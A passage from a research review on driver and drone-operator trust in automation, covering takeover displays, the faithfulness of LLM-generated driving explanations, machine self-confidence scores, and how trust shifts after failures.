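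For Level 3 cars, Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, examined whether a takeover request should present everything at once. Their staged version used a seven-second warning as follows:

1. From the start, it told the driver to take over.
2. After 1.5 seconds, it added the reason, such as a broken-down vehicle ahead.
3. After 3 seconds, it added the recommended manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the right.

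Twenty-one drivers watched videos while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With the staged version of the display, their gaze was more concentrated and they rated the display as more usable. Chen, Li and Chen acknowledge that the drivers may have looked at fewer things partly because there was less to see. The drivers performed no takeovers, which matters because the staged version does not show the recommended manoeuvre until almost half of the available time has passed, when a car at 100 km/h has travelled 83 metres.

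### Displays that people only rated

Several other recent studies asked people how they felt about a display without giving them anything to do. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) was an online experiment in which 74 people took simulated rides in a Level 4 car on three days. For some of them, software used their ratings of trust, safety, mental load and appearance to adjust 16 display settings after each ride, including whether to draw the planned path and how transparent to make it.

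People whose display continued to adapt on the second and third days rated it higher on every measure than those who kept their first-day design. Adapting the display this way is reasonable for making passengers comfortable, but it would be risky for a Level 2 driver, because the software is designed to increase trust and has no information about whether that trust is warranted. If people felt safer when the display hid objects the car had detected with low confidence, the software would learn to hide them.

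Colley and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which drawing the car's planned path increased trust, while drawing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. On a busy street there may be a dozen such predictions, and the viewer has to work out which ones matter.

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, tested how much the amount of information matters compared with the driving situation. They showed 206 people still images of two imaginary drives. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h in a suburb for no visible reason, and a school then came into view from behind some trees. Half the participants saw only the speed and a navigation map. The rest saw everything the car was processing and the action it recommended.

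The fuller display raised trust slightly. On the motorway, a randomly chosen person with the fuller display had roughly a 59% chance of reporting higher trust than someone with the basic one, counting ties as half. A 50% chance would mean no difference. The driving situation affected comfort much more than the display did.

Participants also chose what they would do, from taking over the controls to checking their phone. Tanevska and colleagues used these choices to measure how much autonomy people would allow the car. The fuller display made no significant difference to these choices on the motorway, and in the suburb it made one only when the car slowed down for no apparent reason. This makes sense, because the fuller display explained something that people could not see for themselves, while the danger on the motorway was obvious with either display. These choices are only what people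 said they would do in response to a picture.

### Explanations written by language models

Experimenters used to write a car's explanations in advance, but a language model can now write them during the drive. In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a driving simulator. The system is silent while the car drives steadily, announces ordinary turns, and gives both the action and the reason in an emergency, as in "Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait." Passengers can also ask it questions.

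Luo and colleagues report that the system raised passengers' trust by over 8% on average across three conditions, and by over 30% in ordinary driving. If the average gives the three conditions equal weight, trust must have changed little or even fallen in poor visibility and emergency braking, where an explanation would be most useful. They did not test whether people could supervise the car better.

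*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) also focuses on trust. Its participants described three driving scenarios in their own words, then read a model's answers about the same scenarios and filled in a trust questionnaire. Like Luo's passengers, they did not have to take over a car.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what caused the car's action. A fluent explanation may be only a plausible guess. Suppose a car slows in response to the brake lights of the car in front, and the driver is told that it is slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb. The explanation fits the scene, but the driver may wrongly conclude that the car has detected the pedestrian and will stop if she steps out.

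Engineers could check the explanation by replaying the recorded scene with changes:

| Change to the scene | If the pedestrian was the cause | If the brake lights were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | The car no longer slows | The car still slows |
| Remove the brake lights | The car still slows | The car no longer slows |

If either one alone would have made the car slow down, removing only one changes nothing, so engineers also need to remove both.

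How faithful an explanation can be depends partly on the system's design. In Luo and colleagues' system, GPT-4 receives information about the surroundings and about the car's speed, braking and turns. It can infer a likely reason for the car's behaviour from this information, but it takes no part in the driving decision. If the planner brakes because of a sensor fault, GPT-4 may well attribute the braking to something plausible in the scene.

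Newer driving models produce the reason and the path together. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, writes a short chain of reasoning about a scene and then generates a path. Its developers trained it on examples that link driving decisions to their causes and rewarded it for choosing paths that match its written reasons.

This is an improvement on a separate commentator because the text comes before the path and can influence it. But the text and path can match even if the text didn't determine the path. The model also uses the camera images to generate the path, so it could brake because of something in the images that the text doesn't mention. Engineers could test the text's influence by changing it and leaving the images alone. If they replaced "yield to the cyclist" with "continue at the same speed" and the path stayed the same, that would suggest the text had little influence.

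Direct evidence from driving scenes is scarce. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers questioned a language model about four driving scenes. They asked about causes, why one thing happened instead of another, and what would happen if the scene were different. The model answered correctly for three scenes. For the fourth, it gave a wrong explanation and could not justify it when questioned further.

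The paper proposes that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers such follow-up questions correctly. This test is too lenient for a car, because a model that describes scenes well could answer every question correctly even if the car's planner was responding to something else. The paper's model described scenes but did not drive through them, so it had no action of its own to explain.

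For a supervising driver, the worst case is a text that mentions a hazard the car's path does not avoid. A driver who reads "pedestrian ahead" is likely to wait for the car to brake, even when its path runs through the pedestrian, whereas an attentive driver who sees a pedestrian missing from the text has a chance to realise that the car has missed her. A separate check, like the one suggested for the Recommender, could warn the driver when the text and the path conflict.

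### What production cars show, and what regulators found

Cars on sale already use several of these displays. According to Zhou and colleagues, the head-up display in the AITO M5, a Chinese car, shows a simple drawing of the car and its lane. The Li L9 shows detailed models of surrounding vehicles, including their turn signals, and the AITO M9 uses augmented reality. Tesla's central screen shows the road users the car has detected. It also shows the car's planned path when Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is active.

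General Motors uses a much simpler signal for Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. Its owner's manuals describe a light bar on the steering wheel that is green while the system steers and blue when the driver has temporarily taken over. Flashing red means the driver must take control immediately. The light shows who is steering but not where the car will go next. A camera also checks whether the driver is watching the road.

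Crash investigations suggest that drivers sometimes miss hazards because they aren't paying attention, rather than because they lack information. In April 2024, the US regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. The longest planned path in Wang and colleagues' experiment was also five seconds. An alert driver could have seen the hazard in these crashes through the windscreen, without any display.

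NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use its automation very freely but had a weak system for keeping them engaged. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and controls, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether these were adequate. The crashes show that showing drivers the traffic on a screen is not enough to keep every driver watching the road. NHTSA had no comparable group of cars without the display, so the crashes do not show whether it made drivers less attentive.

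### Whether a reassuring display reduces monitoring

If a display shows nearby cars in their correct places for months, drivers may stop checking it against the road. Eventually they may look at the screen instead of the road, or at neither.

There is some evidence that telling drivers what the car is doing can make them less careful. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This correlation does not show that a display caused either the trust or the inattention. Koo and colleagues' evidence is more direct, though statistically fragile. In their study, the message "Car is braking" itself seemed to make students steer less carefully. A display can also compete with the road for attention. Chen, Li and Chen cite an earlier study in which some drivers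 kept looking at augmented-reality graphics instead of the hazard during an emergency.

Other studies found the opposite. The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads. Advance alerts made drivers more alert and more trusting, but too much information overwhelmed them. Wang and colleagues' displays also raised awareness. Higher trust therefore doesn't always come with less attention, at least in short sessions where people know researchers are watching.

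The content of the display probably makes a difference. In a 2024 editorial on 15 studies of trust in automated vehicles, Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues with an interface that indicated the limits of a Level 2 system. The interface helped drivers pay an appropriate amount of attention and know which mode the car was in, and it increased their trust. Better understanding of the system did not always improve their driving, however. The editorial also describes an interface with a colour theme that people found more trustworthy than a plain one. It led to faster takeovers, but drivers cannot learn what the car can do from a colour theme, so the added trust had no basis in the car's ability.

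A useful display can still do more harm than good if it makes drivers less attentive. For example, drivers without a display might be attentive 90% of the time and, when attentive, catch 80% of the car's silent failures in time. If they catch none when inattentive, they catch 72% overall. With a display, attentive drivers might catch 90%. Drivers would then catch 81% overall if they stayed just as attentive, but only 67.5% if they were attentive 75% of the time. In this example, the display helps only if drivers are attentive more than 80% of the time.

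These numbers are invented, but an experimenter could measure the real ones. Drivers would have to use the same display for weeks, with rare silent failures and an eye tracker recording their attention. Koo, Du and Wang all tested people in a simulator too briefly for a habit of not looking to form. Car makers could collect some of this evidence more easily, because many of their cars already have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. They could compare how often drivers look at the road in their first week with a new display and in their sixth month.

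## Showing how sure the vehicle is of itself

Drivers and drone supervisors cannot check everything a vehicle does, but they could choose better when to look if the display also showed how likely the vehicle was to fail. The delivery drone's display might report any of the following:

| What the display reports | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the surroundings | The headwind is between 3 and 8 m/s | Whether the drone can cope with that wind |
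| The probability that one output is right | The southern route is 90% likely to be the faster one | Whether the faster route is fast enough |
| The chance of completing the task | The drone is 83% likely to reach the gate on time | Whether the estimate is right |

The Mercado experiment displayed uncertainty about the surroundings, while the likelihoods on Trujillo's fullest display were closer to estimates of the chance of completing the task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that the operator has to work out whether uncertainty about the surroundings affects the plan, whereas a confidence level covers the whole plan. However, a confidence level doesn't show the reason for the doubt.

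Researchers use the term *machine self-confidence* for a score that a system calculates to estimate its own ability to do a task. The score is meant to show the operator the system's *competency boundaries*, the limits beyond which the system can no longer do the task to the required standard.

### Calculating the chance of success

In early work by Hutchins and colleagues (2015), experts assigned the confidence values in advance. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that this requires a value for every situation the system might meet, and proposes that the software calculate the values instead. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out five things to assess: the likely outcome, the quality of the planning software, the accuracy of the system's model of the world, its grasp of what the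 user wants, and its past record. They give detailed methods for only the first two.

To estimate the likely outcome, the software goes through these steps:

1. It takes a model of how the drone moves, which engineers may have trained on earlier flights.
2. It simulates the planned flight many times with this model, with different gusts and errors each time.
3. It compares each simulated result with the operator's requirement.
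4. It reports the share of successes, or a score that it calculates from the results.

Suppose the drone has to fly 300 metres to a gate and arrive in 30 seconds, give or take 5. In 83 of 100 simulated flights it arrives within those limits, so the display shows an 83% chance of success. With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 89%. Ten thousand runs would narrow it to less than one percentage point on either side.

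Running more simulations does not help if the model is wrong. The next table assumes that the simulated arrival times follow a bell curve around the planned time, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, and that the real flight meets a steady headwind that the model leaves out. The drone's airspeed is 10 m/s in every case.

| Headwind missing from the model | Average arrival | Chance on the display | Real chance |
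|---|---|---|---|
| None | On time | 83% | 83% |
| 1 m/s | 3.3 s late | 83% | 67% |
| 2 m/s | 7.5 s late | 83% | 25% |

The operator sees the same figure each time. A model can also be too pessimistic, for example if it overestimates the gusts, and the operator may then cancel flights that would have succeeded.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022) uses a group of models to separate uncertainty caused by chance in the task from uncertainty caused by the model's limited knowledge. For example, five separately trained models might all put the drone's chance of success close to 83%. The remaining uncertainty then comes mainly from chance events such as gusts. If the models instead give 97%, 95%, 91%, 79% and 53%, the average is still 83%, but the estimates vary so much that the operator should put little weight on it. However, if all five models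 were trained only on flights in calm air, their estimates may be close together and still all be wrong about wind.

### A score that is not a percentage

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied the method to a simulated fixed-wing drone that had one minute to visit up to six targets. The research came from the University of Colorado Boulder and Draper, an engineering company. Their score also takes account of how far each outcome is from the requirement:

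score = (U − L) / (U + L)

To calculate U, the software multiplies the probability of each acceptable outcome by one more than the number of steps the outcome is above the requirement, then adds up the results. L is the same sum for unacceptable outcomes, using the number of steps below the requirement. The score runs from −1 to 1.

If the operator requires at least three targets, an 83% chance of success can produce very different scores:

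| In 83% of simulated flights | In the other 17% | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone visits 3 targets | It visits 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| The drone visits 3 targets | It visits none | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| The drone visits 6 targets | It visits 2 | 3.32 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

This is useful if visiting no targets is much worse than visiting two. But the software converts the score into words for the operator, and on a scale the Colorado group used in an earlier study, these scores would be "good", "fair" and "very good". An operator who took those words to describe the chance of success would think the flights' chances differed, when each is 83%. When the drone either reaches a gate in time or misses it, a percentage is easier to interpret and to check against the record.

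Conlon and colleagues trained the drone's model on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control commands. They then compared calm air with a steady wind of about 7 m/s and reported that the score captured changes in what the drone could achieve. The training flights and the missions took place in the same simulator, so the comparison does not show how well the score would work in real air. It also did not test how operators would use the score. Draper presents an earlier simulated mission from the same research programme as a way for robots to build trust with people, but reports no trust ratings from operators.

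### Detecting a wrong model during the task

A vehicle can check its model by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the drone meets the 2 m/s headwind, it will have flown 80 metres after 10 seconds instead of the predicted 100. If the prediction had a standard deviation of 10 metres, the drone is two standard deviations from its predicted position, and the chance of an error that large is only about 5% under the model.

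Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used this probability to measure how well a ground robot's model matched reality. A value near 1 means the robot is about where the model predicted, and a value near 0 means its position is very surprising. When the value falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task again and updates the report to the operator.

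| Average match between model and reality | In simulation | With a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model was accurate | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The model left out rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| The model left out an obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The check detects that something is wrong but does not correct the model. If the drone simulates the rest of its flight without changing its wind estimate, it will still predict arriving too early. Conlon and colleagues' robot could add an obstacle to its model when its camera detected one. In the tests with the real robot, the researchers put markers on the obstacles to make them easy to identify.

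Speed is another problem. The check took 3 milliseconds, but a new set of ten simulated runs took 46 seconds on average. A robot that has stopped in front of a box can wait that long, but the delivery drone would have passed the gate before the new estimate was ready. A simpler model would be faster but might be less accurate.

In ten demonstrations with a person in control, the robot's display showed "very bad confidence" at an obstacle. After the supervisor steered around it, the display changed to "very good confidence" and the supervisor handed control back. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the report meant, so the demonstrations show only that the system works as designed.

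### Early results with pilots and drivers

Studies of pilots show why a confidence display might be worth having. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches and encountered ice on the aircraft. Accurate information from a decision aid helped them deal with the ice, but when the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots without an aid, especially if the aid displayed commands.

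McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a decision aid better if they could see its current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also received continual updates on its confidence.

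The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

Two driving-simulator experiments tested the idea in 2013. Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. They also trusted the automation more than drivers without the symbol did.

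Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. These drivers took control faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They trusted the car less than the other group did.

Drivers in both experiments responded better when the car needed help, so the opposite changes in trust do not mean that one of the displays failed. But looking away is safe only if the display reliably shows when the car is in trouble. If the software misses a pedestrian, as in the silent failures that Wang and colleagues tested, the display may still show high confidence.

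### Advice marked "somewhat" or "highly" confident

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran a larger test with the vehicle-selection task. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with the basic display and half with the graphs that explain the Recommender's calculation. The advice was right 75% of the time. Sixty-seven of the students also saw a label on each recommendation stating that the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

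The students learned in training that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%, and the researchers assigned the labels to match. In every 100 missions, the recommendation was right in 30 of the 50 labelled "somewhat" and 45 of the 50 labelled "highly".

The last column of the table combines the two kinds of decision in these proportions.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Correct decisions |
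|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Missions marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| Missions marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 82% |

None of the differences between students with and without labels was significant. This includes decision time, workload, trust and usability, as well as accuracy.

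The labels did affect the students' decisions. When the Recommender was labelled only "somewhat" confident, the students refused more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong, so the label changed only how readily they agreed. Across all missions, their extra caution with this label and their extra agreement with the other roughly cancelled out.

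The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would make students study the graphs more closely and so tell good advice from bad, but they found no sign of this. The graphs raised the hit rate from 86% to 91%, but the labels shifted students' willingness to agree in much the same way with or without the graphs.

The students' unaided performance helps explain the result. Before the experiment, the group with labels got 82% of practice missions right without advice. They did no better with "somewhat confident" advice. With "highly confident" advice they got 88% right, slightly less than the 90% they would have got by accepting all of it.

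Even perfect use of the labels could not have helped much. According to signal detection theory, someone who could tell right advice from wrong as well as these students, and who agreed with it at the best rate, would make about 87 correct decisions in 100 without the labels and 89 with them. This calculation treats accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally serious. The labels could have helped more only by making people check the advice better.

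The labels were also more reliable than a real system's might be, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong and made sure that each label had the stated accuracy. A real Recommender that misses a storm cannot account for it in its confidence calculation, and so might label its wrong advice "highly confident".

### People working with robots that rate themselves

The Colorado group has had more encouraging results. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated ground robot across a map. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it themselves or abort the task. Craters ended the task at once, and debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants' bonus fell by 5 points for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each step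 they steered.

Before some tasks, the display reported the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group of participants saw reports based on 100 simulations of the task, and another saw random reports.

Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, which may explain some of the reduction in failures. Aborting could be a good decision, since it carried a smaller penalty than failing. Trust ratings rose slightly, but not significantly.

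Reliance changed much more clearly than trust. People steered more when the reported confidence was "bad" or "very bad" and left more of the driving to the robot when it was higher. But they tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate. A drone with a wrong wind model could therefore mislead an operator who used the display as intended.

The evidence for fewer failures is weaker than its p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests, because the test treated 904 tasks as independent although each participant completed several. The reports may also have been too optimistic for participants whose robot made half of its moves at random. The paper describes the simulations as using the normal driving program, and if that was true for every robot, they left out the random moves.

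*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also reports an online navigation study in which self-assessment improved performance and increased trust. The two papers may have used some of the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmations. In an earlier experiment by Brett Israelsen with simulated delivery vehicles, self-assessments helped participants accept tasks the vehicles could do and reject those they could not, according to Conlon, Acharya and colleagues.

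### Why the results differ

A confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the flights marked "80%" succeed. Tatasciore's labels were calibrated by design and still did not help, so calibration is not enough. The figure also has to differ between flights likely to succeed and flights likely to fail. If a drone completes three-quarters of its flights, a display that always reads 75% is calibrated, but the operator cannot use it to predict which flights will fail.

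The accuracy of McGuirl and Sarter's icing aid varied far more with its confidence than the Recommender's did. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. The next table shows how often an operator would be right by following a simple rule without checking anything. It assumes that high and low confidence are equally common, and that refusing wrong advice leads to the right action.

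| Rule | Icing aid | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 57% | 75% |
| Accept only high-confidence advice | 82% | 65% |

Refusing low-confidence advice worked well for the pilots but would have worked badly for the students, because most of the Recommender's low-confidence advice was right. "Low confidence" is therefore a poor label unless operators know whether it means 25% or 60%.

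Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, try to improve both properties with a second model that assesses the robot's first estimate. In tests on a navigation task and a robot arm, the second model calibrated the estimates as well as existing methods did. It also separated successes from failures very well, even when the first estimate was much worse at this. It still has to learn from examples, so unfamiliar conditions remain difficult.

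When the operator receives the estimate also matters. An operator who sees a low estimate before launch can postpone the flight or choose another drone, but that estimate cannot account for a storm that forms afterwards. The Colorado participants had this kind of estimate and could also switch control during the task. The pilots received updates during each approach, which probably helped them notice when their first response was not working. The students got each label with the advice and had up to 25 seconds to decide, but could not see how the situation developed afterwards.

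Whether graded confidence helps may also depend on what else the operator has to do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, helped people who were doing another task at the same time. In two experiments where people only had to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, graded confidence did not help, whether it appeared as a rating, a percentage or odds. Someone with time to check every recommendation may gain little from knowing which to check first, while a supervisor with ten drones might gain more. The study with the Recommender did not test this.

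Finally, intervening helps only if the operator has a better option than leaving the vehicle alone. Suppose the drone's chance of reaching the gate on time falls to 60%. Taking over makes sense if the operator would have an 80% chance by steering manually, but it makes things worse if the link is slow and that chance is only 40%. A display that reports only the drone's 60% leaves the operator to guess their own chance of success. The display could also show the estimated chance of success for each alternative, such as steering manually, diverting to a landing site or waiting for the wind to drop.

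## How trust changes after surprises and failures

Operators judge a vehicle by its past behaviour as well as by what it reports about its own chances. Suppose the supervisor of the delivery drone has watched it pass north of storms on twenty flights, and on the next flight it turns south. The turn makes sense if the display shows a second storm to the north, but if the display shows no reason, the supervisor may suspect a fault. That suspicion may fade if the drone arrives on time, or grow if it turns south again on a clear day.

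A change in trust does not always change what the operator does. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, discuss how changing conditions shift "trust thresholds" as well as trust itself. For example, an operator might leave a drone alone as long as their trust is at least 60 out of 100, so they would not intervene if it fell from 90 to 75. Near a town their threshold might be 80, and the same fall would make them take over.

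### Surprises that are not failures

An act can be unexpected without being wrong, and wrong without being unexpected:

| | The operator expected it | The operator did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The act was right | The drone passes north of the storm, as usual | It turns south because of a second storm that the operator cannot see |
| The act was wrong | It arrives late in a strong headwind, as the manual warned | It flies into the storm |

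An operator has good reason to trust the drone less after it flies into the storm, but not after it arrives late if the operator had already allowed for that. The correct turn to the south shows that the operator does not fully understand the planner, which is a reason to learn more about it but not to trust it less. A vehicle with bounded but unpredictable behaviour will often surprise its operator this way, because the limits exist to let it choose such routes safely.

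To measure how a surprising but correct act affects trust, researchers would have to compare it with a routine one. Du and colleagues used a simulated car that responded properly to unexpected events, but every drive contained such events, so they had no routine drive for comparison. Experiments that track trust from one event to the next have mostly used failures or wrong advice instead.

### A car that swerves

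Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people take three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. They could watch videos on a tablet, but remained responsible for safety. A voice asked them eight times per drive to rate how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second combined heavy rain, poor visibility and the threat of losing half the payment for poor driving. The car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times.

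| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Reliance therefore moved in the same direction as stated trust. The slight swerves resemble surprising but bounded behaviour, because the car never left its lane. But they happened alongside the rain and the threat of losing money, so the experiment cannot show how much the swerves alone reduced trust.

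On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, not a significant difference. In the early group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. These drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to watching it about as much as at the start.

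Ebinger and colleagues treat the period of low trust mainly as a drawback, since drivers lose the benefits of automation until they trust it again. The full recovery of trust is also a little worrying. The researchers knew that the car would not swerve again, but the drivers had no explanation of the fault and no evidence that anyone had fixed it. They had seen only a stretch of normal driving, which would have looked the same if the car were still going to swerve at the next patch of worn lane markings.

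### More failures without much less trust

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (*Drones*, 2025) reports a study of how the frequency and intensity of failures affect trust. Twenty students at Beijing Jiaotong University did a standard set of cockpit-like tasks, which the researchers had matched to the work of drone operators, instead of supervising a simulated drone. Each student kept a crosshair on a target with a joystick while automation handled warning lights and gauges, radio settings, and fuel.

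Each student completed ten six-minute trials in random order. One trial had no failures. In the other nine, the automation failed for one, two or three separate minutes, and each time it stopped doing one, two or all three of its tasks, which the student then had to do by hand. After each trial, the student filled in a 12-question trust scale.

Trust fell significantly with both frequency and intensity, but not steadily:

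- Even one failed minute lowered trust compared with no failure. Two or three failed minutes did not lower it significantly further.
- The failure of the warning-light task alone made no significant difference. Trust fell when the radio task failed too, and did not fall significantly further when the fuel task joined them.

The study calls this levelling off a plateau. With only 20 students, it could have missed small further drops in trust. If the plateau is real, it shows poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Automation that fails for one minute in six works 83% of the time, and automation that fails for three works 50%, yet the students trusted the two about equally.

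The students could not choose whether to use the automation, so the experiment did not measure reliance. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at tasks that had failed, but they had to look at those tasks to perform them.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* also reports that failures increased workload by reducing trust, and suggests that designers increase trust to reduce the harm. The evidence that lower trust caused the higher workload is weak, because students rated both at the same time, after the trial. The failures could have lowered trust and, separately, raised workload by giving the students more to do by hand. The advice could also be dangerous. An operator who trusts failing automation may well report a lower workload because they have stopped checking it.

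### One unreliable drone among several

An operator supervising several drones can trust each one according to its own record or let one drone's mistakes lower their trust in all of them. Researchers call the second pattern the *pull-down effect*, in which people trust a reliable drone less when it flies with an unreliable one.

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets, and software labelled the vehicles in their photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could accept the label or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half of the students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer.

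Students without this information trusted all four drones about equally, even when one was unreliable, and checked each drone's photographs about equally often. Students with the information gave trust ratings that matched the drones' accuracy much better, but their decisions improved only slightly.

Some of the uninformed students may not have known which drone was making the mistakes. Nobody told them when an answer was wrong, and they might not have been able to tell from a glance at a photograph. A student who knew there were errors but not which drone made them would have had no reason to trust one drone less than another.

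Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested the pull-down effect with experienced fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Mator and Piper described the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the study was under way. Each pilot monitored four drones in a cockpit simulator across six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target. The researchers used this choice to measure reliance, and they also collected trust ratings.

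The finished study had 13 pilots. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that the unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but did increase their workload. Whether the four drones were all of one type or of two also made no difference. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

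The pilots may have differed from the students because of their expertise, but the procedure could also be the reason. Every pilot learned which drone had made the error, either by noticing it or from the air battle manager, so the pilots were more like Shaw's informed students. The error was also mild. A drone that falls behind and catches up may never have left its permitted position, and a pilot who had not been asked to look for errors might have considered it normal.

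The pull-down effect is sometimes justified. If four drones run the same software, an error by one can be evidence about the others. Suppose an operator sees that one drone is right only 70% of the time, and thinks the cause is equally likely to be a dirty camera on that drone or a fault in the shared software. The other three are then either 100% or 70% accurate, and the operator should expect 85%. Waymo's cars stalled together in the San Francisco power cut because they shared a procedure, so a passenger who saw one stall would have been right to expect others to stall too. To trust each vehicle correctly, the operator needs to know what caused the error as well as which vehicle made it.

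### Wrong advice to pilots and Army operators

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a study of trust in four simulated collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Both researchers work for CAE USA, the training and simulation company that funded the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions in an F-16 simulator.

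In each mission, the aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible air defence sites, some of which were decoys. A score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the individual sensors before deciding, and they learned from a report afterwards whether they had been right. They could rate their trust on a five-point scale at any time, and a tablet prompted them after 45 seconds.

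Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.4 in the other two. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more sites correctly in the two higher-trust missions. The paper's design table lists every recommendation in the third mission as wrong, but its results section describes the first three as right and the last two as wrong. The description in the results section fits that mission's high trust ratings much better.

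Whether reliance followed trust depends on how trust was measured. The running trust score was not significantly related to how often participants followed recommendations or how accurate they were, despite the link with performance claimed in the paper's discussion. Scores from a questionnaire after each mission correlated with both (0.48 and 0.41). Advice quality probably explains some of this correlation, because good advice raises trust, deserves to be followed and leads to correct answers.

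In a US Army study by Wilson, Long and colleagues, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a difference in reliability hardly affected trust. Twenty-two Army drone operators flew a simulated one-hour mission while a new system alerted them to possible armoured vehicles. The share of false alerts was 10% for half of the operators and 30% for the other half. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups.

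There are several plausible reasons. The operators' main job was to find a person in a crowd, and they had to verify every alert anyway, so a false one made little difference to them. In a set of ten alerts, one group would have seen one false alert and the other three, which is not much evidence. The study was also small. The researchers had planned for 34 operators and expected a large effect, but they had only 22 and would have missed even an effect of that size about four times in ten.

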